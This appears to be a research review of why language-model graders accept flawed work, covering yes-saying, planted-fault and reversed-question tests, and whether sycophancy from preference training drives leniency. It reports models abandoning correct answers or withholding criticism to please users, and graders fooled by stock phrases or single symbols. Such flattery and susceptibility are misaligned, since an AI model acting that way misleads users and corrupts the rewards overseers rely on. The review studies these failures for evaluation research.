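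Graders aren't fully consistent either. Hisada and colleagues' main grader changed 7.3% of its verdicts when it judged the same responses twice against identically worded criteria. Some false acceptances are therefore random, and a second run would reverse them.

Their comparison of graders also contains indirect evidence of a lean. Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with the final labels almost equally well, scoring 0.851 and 0.850 on balanced F1, which gives equal weight to yes and no. But Claude's scores for whole consultations were off by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.144 for Qwen's. Claude's errors may have been more one-sided, since errors in opposite directions partly cancel in a consultation's total. They may instead have fallen on criteria worth more points. Neither measure shows whether Claude's scores were too high or too low.

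Looking first at the cases on which all the human labellers agreed helps separate a grader's mistakes from contested labels. Rao and Callison-Burch did this for the rating scales. Of the 72 errors Jev was most confident about on material with several raters, 62 fell on cases where the raters had disagreed and only 10 on cases where they were unanimous. Disagreement was common on this material, so these figures overstate the connection between disagreement and error. For yes/no criteria, a TPR and a TNR calculated only on unanimous cases would show how much of a grader's leniency remains once contested labels are excluded. Anyone who has kept the individual labels can calculate both rates.

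### Why whole answers give a more lenient picture

Most graders of whole answers leaned towards acceptance, often strongly, but there is no such majority among graders of single criteria. Checking criteria one at a time still doesn't remove leniency. In Zhu's test with prepared science answers, nearly all of Claude Haiku 4.5's errors were false acceptances. Luna and DeepSeek each wrongly accepted about 30% of the unmet chemistry criteria. Leniency on single criteria is common, but it depends on the grader, the material and the wording, so knowing only one of these isn't enough to predict it.

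The contrast with whole answers may come partly from the choice of models. The most lenient graders of trivia answers and programming comments were mostly older or smaller models, while the studies of single criteria used many newer ones. On computer tasks, where graders from several generations judged the same runs, the best recent models were close to balanced even on whole answers.

The task probably also matters. A grader of programming comments has to find a fault that nobody has described, and if it finds nothing, it will naturally answer "valid". With a single criterion, the grader is given what to look for, and finding nothing is usually a reason to answer no. The grader can also read a written criterion too literally or add conditions to it, which causes false rejections that a general question about validity would be less likely to produce.

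The error rates on single criteria suggest that graders don't judge whole answers by checking each requirement separately. If DeepSeek judged medical replies with three requirements that way, accepting a reply only if all three passed and making its errors independently, it would accept 45% of flawless replies and reject 86% of those with one fault. That would make it very strict, but graders of whole answers are mostly too lenient, so they presumably form an overall impression or stop once they have found enough that is right. A direct test would have the same graders judge the same answers both as a whole and criterion by criterion, and compare both sets of verdicts with the same human labels.

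## Experiments with planted faults and reversed questions

Disputed labels make it hard to tell a lenient grader from one that applies a different standard. Experimenters can avoid this problem by writing the answers themselves, so that they know what each one contains. They can also keep the answer fixed and reverse the question, which shows whether a grader favours the response or the word "yes". Tests with planted faults confirm that graders can be lenient even when the labels are correct, though recent models rarely miss an obvious fault. Tests with reversed questions have found biases towards both "yes" and "no", but almost none of those tests involved grading.

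### Missing statements

Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade synthetic science answers. Each of 15 questions had a checklist of ten statements, and each answer repeated a random selection of them word for word. Where an answer omitted a statement, Zhu filled the gap with a distractor 65% of the time and otherwise left it empty. A distractor was a sentence on the same sub-topic that made a different claim, so a grader that judged by length or topic would accept many of them.

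The 180 answers with usable output contained about 992 of the statements on their checklists and lacked about 808. The published error rates imply that Haiku marked 84 of the missing statements as present, a false acceptance rate of 10.4%, and only 1 of the present statements as missing. These errors account for the extra 0.46 points per answer. The 95% interval for the false acceptance rate is wide, from 5.5% to 15.5%, because answers to the same question share a checklist and only 13 questions had usable output.

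One answer about how a refrigerator works included the point that expansion cools the refrigerant but did not mention a valve. Haiku still credited it with the statement that the liquid refrigerant passes through an expansion valve, which lowers its pressure. The same answer contained a distractor, the claim that evaporation releases heat into the interior. Haiku correctly did not count this as the statement that the refrigerant evaporates by absorbing heat.

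Anyone who knows how refrigerators work could infer the valve. The grader may have filled the gap from its own knowledge, which is a different failing from being too ready to approve. The spread of the errors fits this explanation, since 25 of the 85 fell on five of the 130 checklist lines, and 96 lines had none. A general habit of approval would presumably spread them more evenly. A better test would compare empty gaps with gaps filled with a distractor, since a contradictory sentence should block the inference. Zhu's published data don't mark which sentences are distractors, but anyone could identify many of them from how they recur, as Zhu did for the refrigerator answer.

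Since "yes" always earned a point, the experiment can't distinguish leniency from yes-saying.

### Nonsense reasoning

A planted fault can also test a grader that picks the better of two answers instead of giving a yes or no. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) gave this task to seven language models and eight decision models. The pairs of answers came from CALM, an earlier collection of tests for bias in such judges. One test, called fallacy oversight, starts with two answers to each of 500 mathematics and science questions. Both reach the correct result, but one is clearer. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the clearer answer so that its reasoning was nonsense but its conclusion stayed the same.

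In one example, a book costs $4, a magazine costs half as much, and a pen costs $1 less than the magazine. The rewritten answer divides by the number of unicorn horns in a fairy tale, subtracts the square root of a dragon's scale, and concludes that the pen costs $1. A judge that preferred this answer before the rewrite should now prefer the competing answer.

GPT-3.5 Turbo kept its original verdict on 38% of the pairs. Some of that is chance, because a judge may change its verdict when it is given the same prompt twice. To estimate how often this happens, the researchers sent each original prompt again, and GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 3% of its verdicts. They subtracted this from the 38%, which left 35% of the flaws overlooked beyond chance.

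The subtraction works because a judge can keep its verdict in two ways. It can overlook the flaw, or it can notice the flaw and then happen to flip back. If b is the share of flaws that it overlooks, r is the chance of a random flip, and the two are independent, then

share of verdicts kept = b × (1 − r) + (1 − b) × r

Subtracting r leaves b × (1 − 2r). A judge that tossed a coin would keep half its verdicts when the question was reversed, but it would also change half on a repeat, so its score would be zero. For more consistent judges, the score is slightly lower than b. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score of 35% corresponds to a b of about 37%.

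However, the formula also counts some correct verdicts as oversights. If a judge already preferred the less clear answer, ruining the clearer one should not change its verdict. The last column of the table estimates how often this could have happened, based on each judge's accuracy on the unaltered pairs in the other tests that draw on this set of questions.

| Judge | Flaws overlooked beyond chance | Already preferred the less clear answer (approximate) |
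|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10% | 4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 7% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5% | 3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 2% |

Most of GPT-6.1 Sol's apparent oversights may therefore be correct verdicts, while GPT-3.5 Turbo still overlooked roughly a fifth of the flaws. The decision models scored between 1% and 12%. Clef Flash scored highest, and it had already preferred the less clear answer about 8% of the time.

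So recent judges nearly always notice reasoning this bad, but they may still be lenient graders. A judge that picks the better of two answers doesn't have to decide whether either is good enough, so its threshold for saying yes doesn't affect the result. It could choose correctly on all 500 pairs and still pass both answers if it graded them separately. The faults were also far more obvious than an omitted valve or an unsupported step in an otherwise sensible argument.

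### Asking the opposite question

An experimenter can separate yes-saying from a belief about the content by asking a grader whether a summary of a trial includes the number of participants, and then whether it omits that number. A grader that answers from a belief about the summary, even a mistaken one, will say yes to one question and no to the other, while a yes-sayer will say yes to both. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) applies the same logic to moral dilemmas, where a reader can recognize an incoherent pair of answers without knowing the right answer.

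| Grader | Number present: "Does it include it?" | Number present: "Does it omit it?" | Number missing: "Does it include it?" | Number missing: "Does it omit it?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Lenient | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yes-saying | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No-saying | No | No | No | No |
| Misreads "omit" as "include" | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Real graders will mix these patterns, but a simple count still helps. If a grader answers both questions about 100 summaries, it should say yes 100 times in total. More than that means it leans towards "yes", and fewer means it leans towards "no". Leniency doesn't affect the total, because each wrong yes to "include" comes with a wrong no to "omit". The test needs both good and faulty summaries because a model that misreads "omit" looks like a yes-sayer on the good ones and a no-sayer on the faulty ones, as the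 last row of the table shows.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* turns the same idea into a measurement by asking models whether using a tool would be wise and, separately, whether it would be unwise. It treats each model's threshold as the sum of a disposition to use the tool and a bias towards one answer word. Reversing the question reverses the sign of the bias, so half the sum of the two thresholds gives the disposition and half their difference gives the bias.

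Some models tended to answer "no" whichever way the question was worded. They said yes only 15–20% of the time to "wise" and, with one exception, 9–26% of the time to the reversed wordings. The first result alone would suggest that they were reluctant to use tools, and the second alone that they were eager. The study also tried five other wordings in which "yes" still meant "use the tool", and at least 15 of the 16 models still appeared reluctant. Checking several paraphrases is therefore no substitute for reversing the question.

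The two questions should also be true opposites, which is hard to achieve. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* swaps "approve" for "oppose" and acknowledges that these aren't perfect complements, since someone can do neither. The wording of a negation can also affect accuracy. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* found accuracy gaps of up to 64 points between questions with the same meaning, and whether they used a prefix, as in "incorrect", or the word "not" made a large difference.

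A question can also suggest an answer by mentioning it. *FramingQA* (2026) addresses this by asking each question in a plain and a negated form, so that the right answer flips but the question still names the same option. In grading, a criterion always names the feature to look for, which may prompt a grader to see it. Such a grader would say yes when asked whether a response includes the feature and no when asked whether it omits it. A lenient grader would give the same answers, so reversing the question wouldn't distinguish suggestion from leniency.

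### Survey-style tests

Researchers first looked for yes-saying in language models by adapting the methods that pollsters use on people. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models for five known survey biases, including acquiescence. No model matched the human pattern on all five. Every model also changed its answers significantly after edits that shouldn't have mattered, so a shift in the predicted direction wasn't good evidence of a human-like bias.

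Their test of acquiescence was also small, with 176 questions, and awkwardly worded. One question originally asked people whether they mostly share news on social media or mostly receive it. The reworded version began with "wouldn't you say" and asked about sharing. Braun objected that a yes to such a question can be ambiguous, and designed a larger study with about 38,000 question variations. He gave five models nine classification tasks on legal texts, seven in English and one each in German and Polish, and required one-word replies.

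Each question came in five wordings. The neutral one offered two named options, such as "Hearsay" or "Other Statement". The others asked whether the first option was right, whether the model agreed that it was, whether the model disagreed, and "Don't you agree?" If models share the human habit of saying yes, they should choose the first option more often when that means answering "yes".

In English, by contrast, moving from the neutral choice to a plain yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to the second option by 31% to 203%. In the "disagree" wording, "no" means agreement with the statement, yet four of the five models still gave more noes than they had given second options in the neutral wording. Braun concluded that the models lean towards the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

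The printed counts don't support that conclusion well. In the "disagree" wording, a model that thinks the first option is right should answer no. The number of noes should therefore match the number of times it chose the first option in the neutral wording, but Braun compares it with the number of times it chose the second. Llama-3.1-8B chose the first option 2,915 times and the second 479 times, and said no to "disagree" 1,390 times. That is a 190% rise from 479 but a 52% fall from 2,915. Compared with first-option choices, "no" became rarer in all five models.

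Adding up the yeses to "agree" and "disagree" avoids the neutral wording altogether. Each model answered both for 3,394 English questions.

| Model | Yes to "agree" | Yes to "disagree" | Yeses per 100 questions asked both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,279 | 2,004 | 126 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1,416 | 2,660 | 120 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2,557 | 1,789 | 128 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,289 | 3,125 | 130 |
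| GPT-4o | 1,417 | 1,918 | 98 |

By this test, four of the models lean towards "yes" and GPT-4o hardly does. On at least 30% of the questions, Llama-3.3-70B must have said "yes" both when asked if it agreed with a statement and when asked if it disagreed. For each of the four models, more than half of the surplus of "yes" answers comes from a single task, deciding whether a sentence defines a term. On that task, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-27B agreed that nearly every sentence was a definition, so they could have produced many of their double yeses by misreading "disagree" as "agree".

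The table follows the labels in Braun's main results table. His text, however, describes the answers to "disagree" as already reversed. If that applies to these counts, two models would lean towards "yes" and three towards "no". The labels are more plausible, because otherwise GPT-4o would have misread about nine in ten of the "disagree" questions on three tasks where it was over 90% accurate in the "agree" wording. Either way, the models don't all lean towards "no".

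The neutral wording is also a poor baseline. The first option was right for about half of the English questions, but the models chose it between 52% and 88% of the time. Much of the excess comes from a task on liability caps, where the options were "Cap" and "Uncapped". Half of the clauses set a cap, yet four of the five models answered "Cap" at least 94% of the time, presumably because "Uncapped" is an odd description of a clause about something else. When the question became "Does the clause specify a cap?", the models answered "no" much more often. This task accounts for at least 72% of each model's overall rise in "no" answers.

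On the plain yes/no question, two models answered yes more often than was correct and three less often. All five answered yes more often when asked "do you agree", and more often still when asked "don't you agree", for a total increase of 5 to 16 percentage points. This resembles human acquiescence, though the ambiguity of "don't you agree" weakens the comparison.

### Leans that differ between models

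*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* gives better evidence on fixed answers because it reverses the question and the right answers follow from logic. In one prompt, Savir is probably going to be at a party, and the question is whether it is true that he might be there. In the reversed version, the question is whether it is false. Other prompts contain invalid inferences, so "no" is sometimes the right answer to the "is it true" version too.

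The study scores each of its 29 models by the lower of two accuracies, one for questions whose right answer is yes and one for questions whose right answer is no. A model that always answers yes gets zero, and a coin toss gets 50%. Only 9 models beat chance. Most of the others strongly favored one word, "yes" for some and "no" for others.

These questions test a narrow kind of reasoning, and models may favour "yes" or "no" mainly when they can't work out the answer. That would fit the mixture model in *Judging the Judges*, in which a grader guesses whenever it doesn't apply the criterion. A grader might then show no preference on easy criteria but a strong one on hard criteria. Which answer it favours would depend on the model, so finding that one grader leans towards "yes" wouldn't justify assuming that another does.

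### A preference for "(B)"

A model can favor a label that has nothing to do with agreement. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Your LLM Judge may be biased*, asked the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 whether snippets of film reviews were "(A) Negative" or "(B) Positive". It classified 100% of the positive reviews correctly but only 15% of the negative ones.

In a grader, those rates would look like extreme leniency. But when Papadatos and Freedman changed the options to "(A) Positive" and "(B) Negative", the model mostly chose "Negative". Because the option it chose more often had come last both times, they then printed (B) above (A). The model still chose (B) more often. Neither a bias toward positive verdicts nor the position of the option could explain all three results.

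Finally, they replaced the letters with "(P) Positive" and "(N) Negative". Accuracy fell to 75% on positive reviews but rose to 96% on negative ones, so the model had been able to recognise most negative reviews all along. With positive reviews as the "met" cases, discrimination (TPR + TNR − 1) rose from 0.15 to 0.71, and the apparent lean towards "positive" became a smaller lean towards "negative".

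Llama 2 is old and small, and this behavior may have disappeared, but labels can still affect newer results. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, rewording the question or listing "No" before "Yes" barely changed how models ranked at distinguishing good uses of a tool from bad ones, with rank correlations of 0.87 or more. With lettered options and "No" first, the correlation fell to 0.58. True positive and true negative rates measured with one set of labels may therefore not hold for another.

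### Reversed questions in grading

None of these reversed questions involved marking someone's work. Braun's models judged whether a clause restricted competition or a statement was hearsay, and neither answer praised or criticised the text, so his results could show a preference for a word but not leniency. They also came from one-word answers by models that developers have since replaced, while many graders now reason before giving a verdict.

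*JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how much graders' verdicts change with the wording of the prompt, came close to running the missing test with reversed questions. An earlier version included the question "does this response contain factual errors?" alongside questions where "yes" meant that the response was accurate. But it scored graders on whether they gave the same answer each time, so a grader that always said yes would have counted as perfectly consistent, while an accurate grader, which had to answer yes to one question and no to the other, counted as inconsistent.

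The developers removed the reversed question and published no analysis with the answers converted. They report that the apparent rate of changed verdicts was nearly the same for every grader, which they attribute to the scoring. The similar rates are also very weak evidence that no grader was much more prone to yes-saying than the others, because yes-saying would have lowered that grader's rate.

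Zhu's constructed answers, released with the checklists and the grader's verdicts, would suit a proper test. Someone could ask Haiku the same 1,800 questions again as "Does the answer omit this statement?" The truth is known for each one, and "omit" is close to an exact opposite of "include". If Haiku still credited the 84 missing statements by answering no, its errors would come from leniency or from inferring what the answer left out. If it answered yes, they would come from a preference for the word "yes". The statements that are present would also test for this preference, since a yes-sayer would claim that the answer omits those too.

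### If graders are lenient but not yes-sayers

Leniency can arise without the word "yes", since graders that chose between labels such as "valid" and "invalid" were also lenient. No one appears to have measured how much the word adds to leniency when a rubric asks for yes or no.

How much rewording a question can help depends on how much yes-saying contributes to the grader's leniency. Suppose a grader checks summaries that all omit the number of participants. In this invented example, it says yes to "Does it include the number?" 70% of the time and yes to "Does it omit the number?" 50% of the time. It therefore misses the fault in 70% of cases under the first wording and 50% under the second. Yes-saying accounts for the 20-point difference, so switching to the second wording removes 20 of every 70 false acceptances and leaves the other 50.

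If the same grader were lenient but had no preference for "yes", it might answer yes to the first question 60% of the time and to the second 40% of the time, letting the fault pass in 60% of cases under either wording. Averaging the two results would cancel a preference for "yes", but here the average would still be 60%.

A consistency check would also fail to catch leniency. A developer could ask both questions and send every contradictory pair of answers to a person, which would quickly catch a yes-sayer. But if a lenient grader says that a missing number is there and denies that it's missing, its answers are consistent and both wrong. This agreement would make a false acceptance look more reliable than it is.

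Reversing some of the criteria to ask about faults instead of merits, as survey designers do to balance out acquiescence, would not correct leniency. A yes-sayer's errors on the two kinds of question partly cancel, but a lenient grader's errors raise the score on both.

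## Whether trained agreeableness explains the leniency

If a preference for the word "yes" doesn't fully explain leniency, the next cause to consider is the training that makes a language model an agreeable assistant. This is plausible, but nearly all the evidence comes from chat, and the few relevant experiments on graders are inconclusive.

### How training can teach agreement

Developers start with a base model, which has only learned to predict the next token of ordinary text, then tune it in stages. In instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns from requests paired with good replies. In preference training, it learns from pairs of replies to the same request, where a person or another model chose one over the other. If people tend to prefer the reply that agrees with them, the model learns to agree with users even when they are wrong, which researchers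 call sycophancy.

Sharma and colleagues (2023) provided the best-known support for that explanation. They found that widely used assistants were sycophantic, and that both people and models trained on people's preferences often favoured a well-written sycophantic reply (recounted in Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026, *Don't Blame The Preferences*). But Perez and colleagues (2022) had already found that large base models agreed with a user's stated opinion, and that preference training neither added to this nor removed it (cited in Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*).

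Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy at each training stage in three models whose developers had released the intermediate versions. They tested separately how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, how often it sides with an opinion the user has stated, and how often it protects the user's self-image, for example by accepting a doubtful premise. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses.

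| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Abandons a correct answer | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Abandons a correct answer | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
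| Sides with the user's opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Protects the user's self-image | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Protects the user's self-image | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Protects the user's self-image | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average, and three of those four rows belong to OLMo 3. The largest rise after SFT was OLMo 3's, from 81.8% to 93.5%, and it came in a later stage that rewards answers a program can check.

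Preference training nearly halved how often Tülu 3 disagreed with the user on the opinion test, from 15.2% of the time after SFT to 8.0%. Yang and colleagues stress that the SFT versions already had at least 92% of the sycophancy measured after preference training. For Tülu 3, that ratio understates the effect of preference training, because the test offers two options and a model that ignored the user would still agree about half the time.

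The effect of preference training also depends on which pairs of replies are used. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that Tülu 3's official preference training slightly lowered its sycophancy, but that training the same SFT version on either of two other sets of pairs more than doubled it. In one set, a strong model wrote all the preferred replies and a weaker model wrote all the rejected ones. The paper suggests that the strong model was probably more sycophantic than the weaker one, and that the trained model learned this difference from the pairs.

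Yao and colleagues argue that "sycophancy" covers two behaviours with different origins. They tested 13 versions of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. A claim such as "I think the answer is B" placed before the question swayed both base and tuned models, and every base model gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. But when the user objected to a finished answer without giving a reason, the base models mostly kept their answers, while the released models dropped more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly. Tülu 3 did worst after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training improved it.

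In Yang and colleagues' first test, by contrast, the base models gave in to users more often than the tuned ones did. The users in that test offered reasons and citations, and another language model graded the free-form replies, so the two results may not conflict. Neither result supports the idea that preference training is the main source of sycophancy.

### From chat to grading

Graders may accept bad work for the same reason that models praise a user's bad idea. Jain and colleagues use the term "agreeableness bias" for a pattern of error rates, and they don't test its cause, though the term suggests this one. They plotted each grader's TNR against its rating in a public contest where people vote for the better of two replies, and noted that highly rated models can have a poor TNR. If pleasing people made graders lenient, popular models should be the most lenient, other things being equal,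 but popular models are also more capable.

In a chat, the model responds to the person whose opinion it is assessing, but in a grading call it responds to an evaluator who wants to know about faults, usually in another model's work. Tuning might have made the grader reluctant to criticise anything, which would make it lenient with everyone. If tuning instead made it defer to whoever it is talking to, it should follow the evaluator's instructions and be lenient mainly when the evaluator submits their own work.

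Of the two behaviours that Yao and colleagues describe, deference to a claim in the prompt looks more like what happens in grading. The grader reads a response written as if it were correct, or an agent's log that may end with a claim that the task is complete, but nobody argues with the grader's verdict. Base models already defer to such claims, so a grader could be sycophantic in this sense without having learned it from people's approval.

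Leniency also has at least four possible causes that don't involve pleasing anyone:

- The grader says yes when it is unsure, as in the mixture model from *Judging the Judges*.
- It finds some evidence that the criterion is met and stops looking.
- It infers content that the response never states, like the expansion valve in Zhu's refrigerator answer.
- It has learned that most answers are acceptable, so it needs strong evidence before rejecting one.

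These explanations make different predictions. The table assumes that each cause acts alone and that "yes when unsure" means the literal word.

| Explanation | Tuned version compared with its base | User's own work compared with a stranger's | Asked whether a fault is present | More reasoning or a shorter text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agreeableness | More lenient | More lenient, if it defers to the user | Misses the fault | Little change |
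| Yes when unsure | No fixed difference | Same | Reports false faults | Less lenient |
| Stops at some evidence | No fixed difference | Same | Reports a fault on a partial match | Less lenient |
| Infers unstated content | No fixed difference | Same | Misses omissions | Little change |
| Expects acceptable work | No fixed difference | Same | Misses the fault | Less lenient |

No single column identifies the cause. Reversing the question's wording would separate agreeableness from a default "yes", but not from an expectation that most work is good. No one appears to have tested reversed wording properly on graders. Testing for the expectation would require telling the grader that half the answers are bad, or showing it a run of bad ones, and checking whether its threshold for accepting an answer moves. In Mazaheri and Mazaheri's experiment, an earlier repair exchange made graders more accepting,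 so recent context can move the threshold without retraining.

### Base models as graders

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) comes closest to comparing base and tuned graders. It had the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B score the same conference papers, public comments on proposed regulations, and stories on 24 criteria per task. The researchers then used the scores to predict what people had decided, such as whether a conference accepted a paper. As a check, they mixed in texts made of shuffled words and required each grader to score real texts above these at least 80% of the time.

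The table gives the results for Gemma. A prediction score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Material | Real text above scrambled, base | Real text above scrambled, tuned | Predicts human decision, base | Predicts human decision, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 75% | 99.9% | 0.559 | 0.663 |
| Public comments | 47% | 81% | 0.602 | 0.650 |
| Stories | 63% | 100% | 0.564 | 0.642 |

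The base version failed the check on all three tasks. Llama's results were even harder to use because, when it wrote out its scores, its base version gave only 0 or 10, and its tuned version gave the same score on 67% to 95% of calls, depending on the task. Even with instructions rewritten to suit each model, Gemma's base version stayed well behind its tuned version. The paper concludes that base models of this size can't grade against a rubric, so comparing them with tuned models mixes the effect of making a model able to grade with any other effects of tuning.

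The experiment also couldn't have detected leniency. Its prediction score depends on the order in which a grader ranks the items, and a grader that added two points to every item's score would rank them in the same order.

A comparison that starts after instruction tuning would avoid the first problem, because the SFT version can already follow a grading prompt. Researchers could give the SFT, preference-trained and final versions of Tülu 3 or OLMo 3 the same labelled work, half of it bad, and calculate each version's TPR and TNR. If preference training made the model more inclined to approve, it should accept more of both the good and the bad work. For example, if the TPR rose from 80% to 90% and the TNR fell from 70% to 53%, d′, which measures how well the model separates good work from bad, would stay at about 1.4. If the model had instead become worse at detecting faults, the TNR would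 fall without a matching rise in the TPR. No one appears to have published this test.

Any comparison of a model's base and tuned versions should record the probabilities behind the verdicts as well as the verdicts themselves. Yao and colleagues found that tuning made models favor their preferred answer much more strongly, multiplying its lead in log-odds by roughly two to twenty. Suppose that on an unmet criterion the base version gives "yes" a probability of 60% and the tuned version 95%. If the grader draws its verdicts at random from those probabilities, false acceptances rise from 60% to 95%. Tuning would only have strengthened an existing preference for the wrong answer, but the verdicts alone would make this look like newly learned approval.

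Tuning might also cause leniency by changing the work being graded instead of the grader. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) followed Tülu 3.1 and OLMo 2 through four stages of training and had three other models rate their answers. The answers became far more accurate, but the raters became no better at using the accompanying justifications to tell right answers from wrong ones. On school mathematics problems, the raters did this best with the supervised fine-tuned versions and worse after preference training. The paper suggests that preference training makes all answers more fluent, which removes cues that would have exposed the wrong ones. If so, even a grader that wasn't trained to be agreeable would accept more wrong answers.

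### The user's work and a stranger's

One way to test whether graders defer to the person they are answering is to present the same work once as the user's and once as a stranger's. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, ran a similar test on 200 posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Seven models first evaluated "the narrator's actions" and then replied to the same post as though the user had written it.

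When a model had first judged a post's narrator to be in the wrong, its reply to the user left out that judgment in 27.7% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 46.3% for Llama-3.3-70B. Changes in the other direction were rare. Llama made one such change among the 25 narrators it had first cleared (4.0%).

However, the two prompts differed in more than the author, because the first asked for an evaluation and the second contained only the post. A model may leave out criticism because nobody asked for it, whereas a grader is always asked. Another comparison avoids this problem by keeping the user's post and adding information about the user's mood. This made most of the models withhold criticism more often, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's sycophancy rose by 17 to 25 points. So these models respond to the person as well as the content, at least in conversation.

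Formal evaluation seems to weaken sycophancy. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) gave models two conflicting answers, either side by side for evaluation or with the second as a user's objection to the model's own answer. Models endorsed the second answer more often when it came as an objection, although the argument was identical. Most graders' work resembles the side-by-side setting, so rates measured in chat probably overstate how much sycophancy contributes to leniency.

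*The Memory Trap* (2026) had models grade 1,000 mathematical proofs with notes from an earlier session in memory. Notes about empathy raised the grades that both of the Opus models tested gave to 538 flawed proofs, even when the grader had a reference solution and a rubric. This is the best evidence that a social cue with no bearing on a proof can make a grader lenient. But between 30% and 70% of the empathy notes also contained an explicit rule for evaluating the user's work, so some of the effect may come from models following that rule.

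Notes about rigour led all five models to give the 462 strong proofs lower grades. A general reluctance to criticise doesn't predict that. A readiness to adopt whatever attitude the context suggests would predict both results, because it would make a grader lenient or harsh depending on its instructions.

Graders also respond to cues unrelated to the user. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that scores for identical work shifted when a label attributed it to the grader itself or to another model. *Context Over Content* (2026) tested the effect of telling graders what their verdicts would lead to. When Qwen2.5-72B read that a model might be retrained, the rate at which it gave what appear to be unfavourable verdicts on incorrect responses fell 6.0 points from 38.7%. The drop was 5.3 points when the prompt mentioned decommissioning and 4.0 when it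 mentioned deployment. Effects of this size could add to leniency but are far too small to explain a grader that accepts three quarters of bad work.

### What the mistakes look like

Graders' errors give more direct support to the rival explanations. Besides criteria that the response only partly met, Mahmoud and colleagues found two other common types of false acceptance. In 34.6% of cases the grader credited something the response left unstated, and in 29.4% it matched the criterion too loosely, for instance by accepting any discussion of the right topic. The proportions were nearly the same for a weak grader and a strong one, although the weak one made about seven times as many of these errors.

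Those categories describe the mistakes but don't prove what caused them. The researchers based them partly on the grader's own explanation of its verdict, and a grader that leaned towards approval for some other reason would still have to cite something in the response, such as a partial match or a generous inference. The sample also contains only false acceptances, so it can't show whether the same graders were equally careless when they rejected responses.

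Graders stopping once they find some evidence can't explain every false acceptance. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on graders used in training, reports that single symbols or stock opening phrases led Llama-3-70B to accept wrong answers 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o 14.6% of the time. A single symbol gives a grader no evidence to stop at, and it doesn't flatter anyone either.

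If leniency comes from missing faults, better models should be less lenient. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) had 12 models grade one another and found that higher-ranked models gave lower scores, with a correlation of −0.685. Part of this correlation comes from the design, because the top model grades 11 weaker models while the bottom model grades 11 stronger ones. The top model should therefore give lower scores even if both are equally strict. With only 12 models, the true correlation could also be much weaker.

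There is little evidence on how extra reasoning affects leniency. In *RubricEval*'s side experiment, extra reasoning narrowed the range of pass rates instead of lowering them all. This is consistent with graders guessing in different directions when they haven't worked out the answer.

### Strict graders had the same kind of training

Many tuned models aren't lenient. GPT-5.6 Luna was very strict on medical advice, and GPT-5.2 was strict on one kind of chart and lenient on another, even though its tuning was the same for both. Tuning may contribute to leniency, but it doesn't simply make graders approve of work in general.

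Leniency also varies widely among tuned models. On medical answers, Mahmoud and colleagues found that false acceptances made up 4.4% of GPT-5's verdicts and 37.1% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven models that handle both images and text graded the same conversations, and the average scores they gave ranged from 0.404 to 0.720. These averages don't show which graders were wrong, but they show that the choice of tuned grader can change the average score by more than 0.3.

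Training a model specifically to grade can make it very strict. *Checking the Checkers* cites AceMath-7B-RM, a model built to score mathematical solutions, which accepted only 2.0% of incorrect solutions but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Its developers did not train it as a chat assistant, so it is weaker evidence against the agreeableness hypothesis than Luna is.

The hypothesis could still be true in a more limited form: some tuning methods may produce lenient graders and others strict ones, just as different sets of preference pairs pushed Tülu 3's sycophancy in opposite directions. A test would measure sycophancy and leniency in the same models, ideally in several versions that share a base and differ only in their preference data. The case for trained agreeableness would be much stronger if the versions that gave in to users most often also accepted the most bad work, without getting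 worse at telling good work from bad.

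## What lenient verdicts do when they are the training reward

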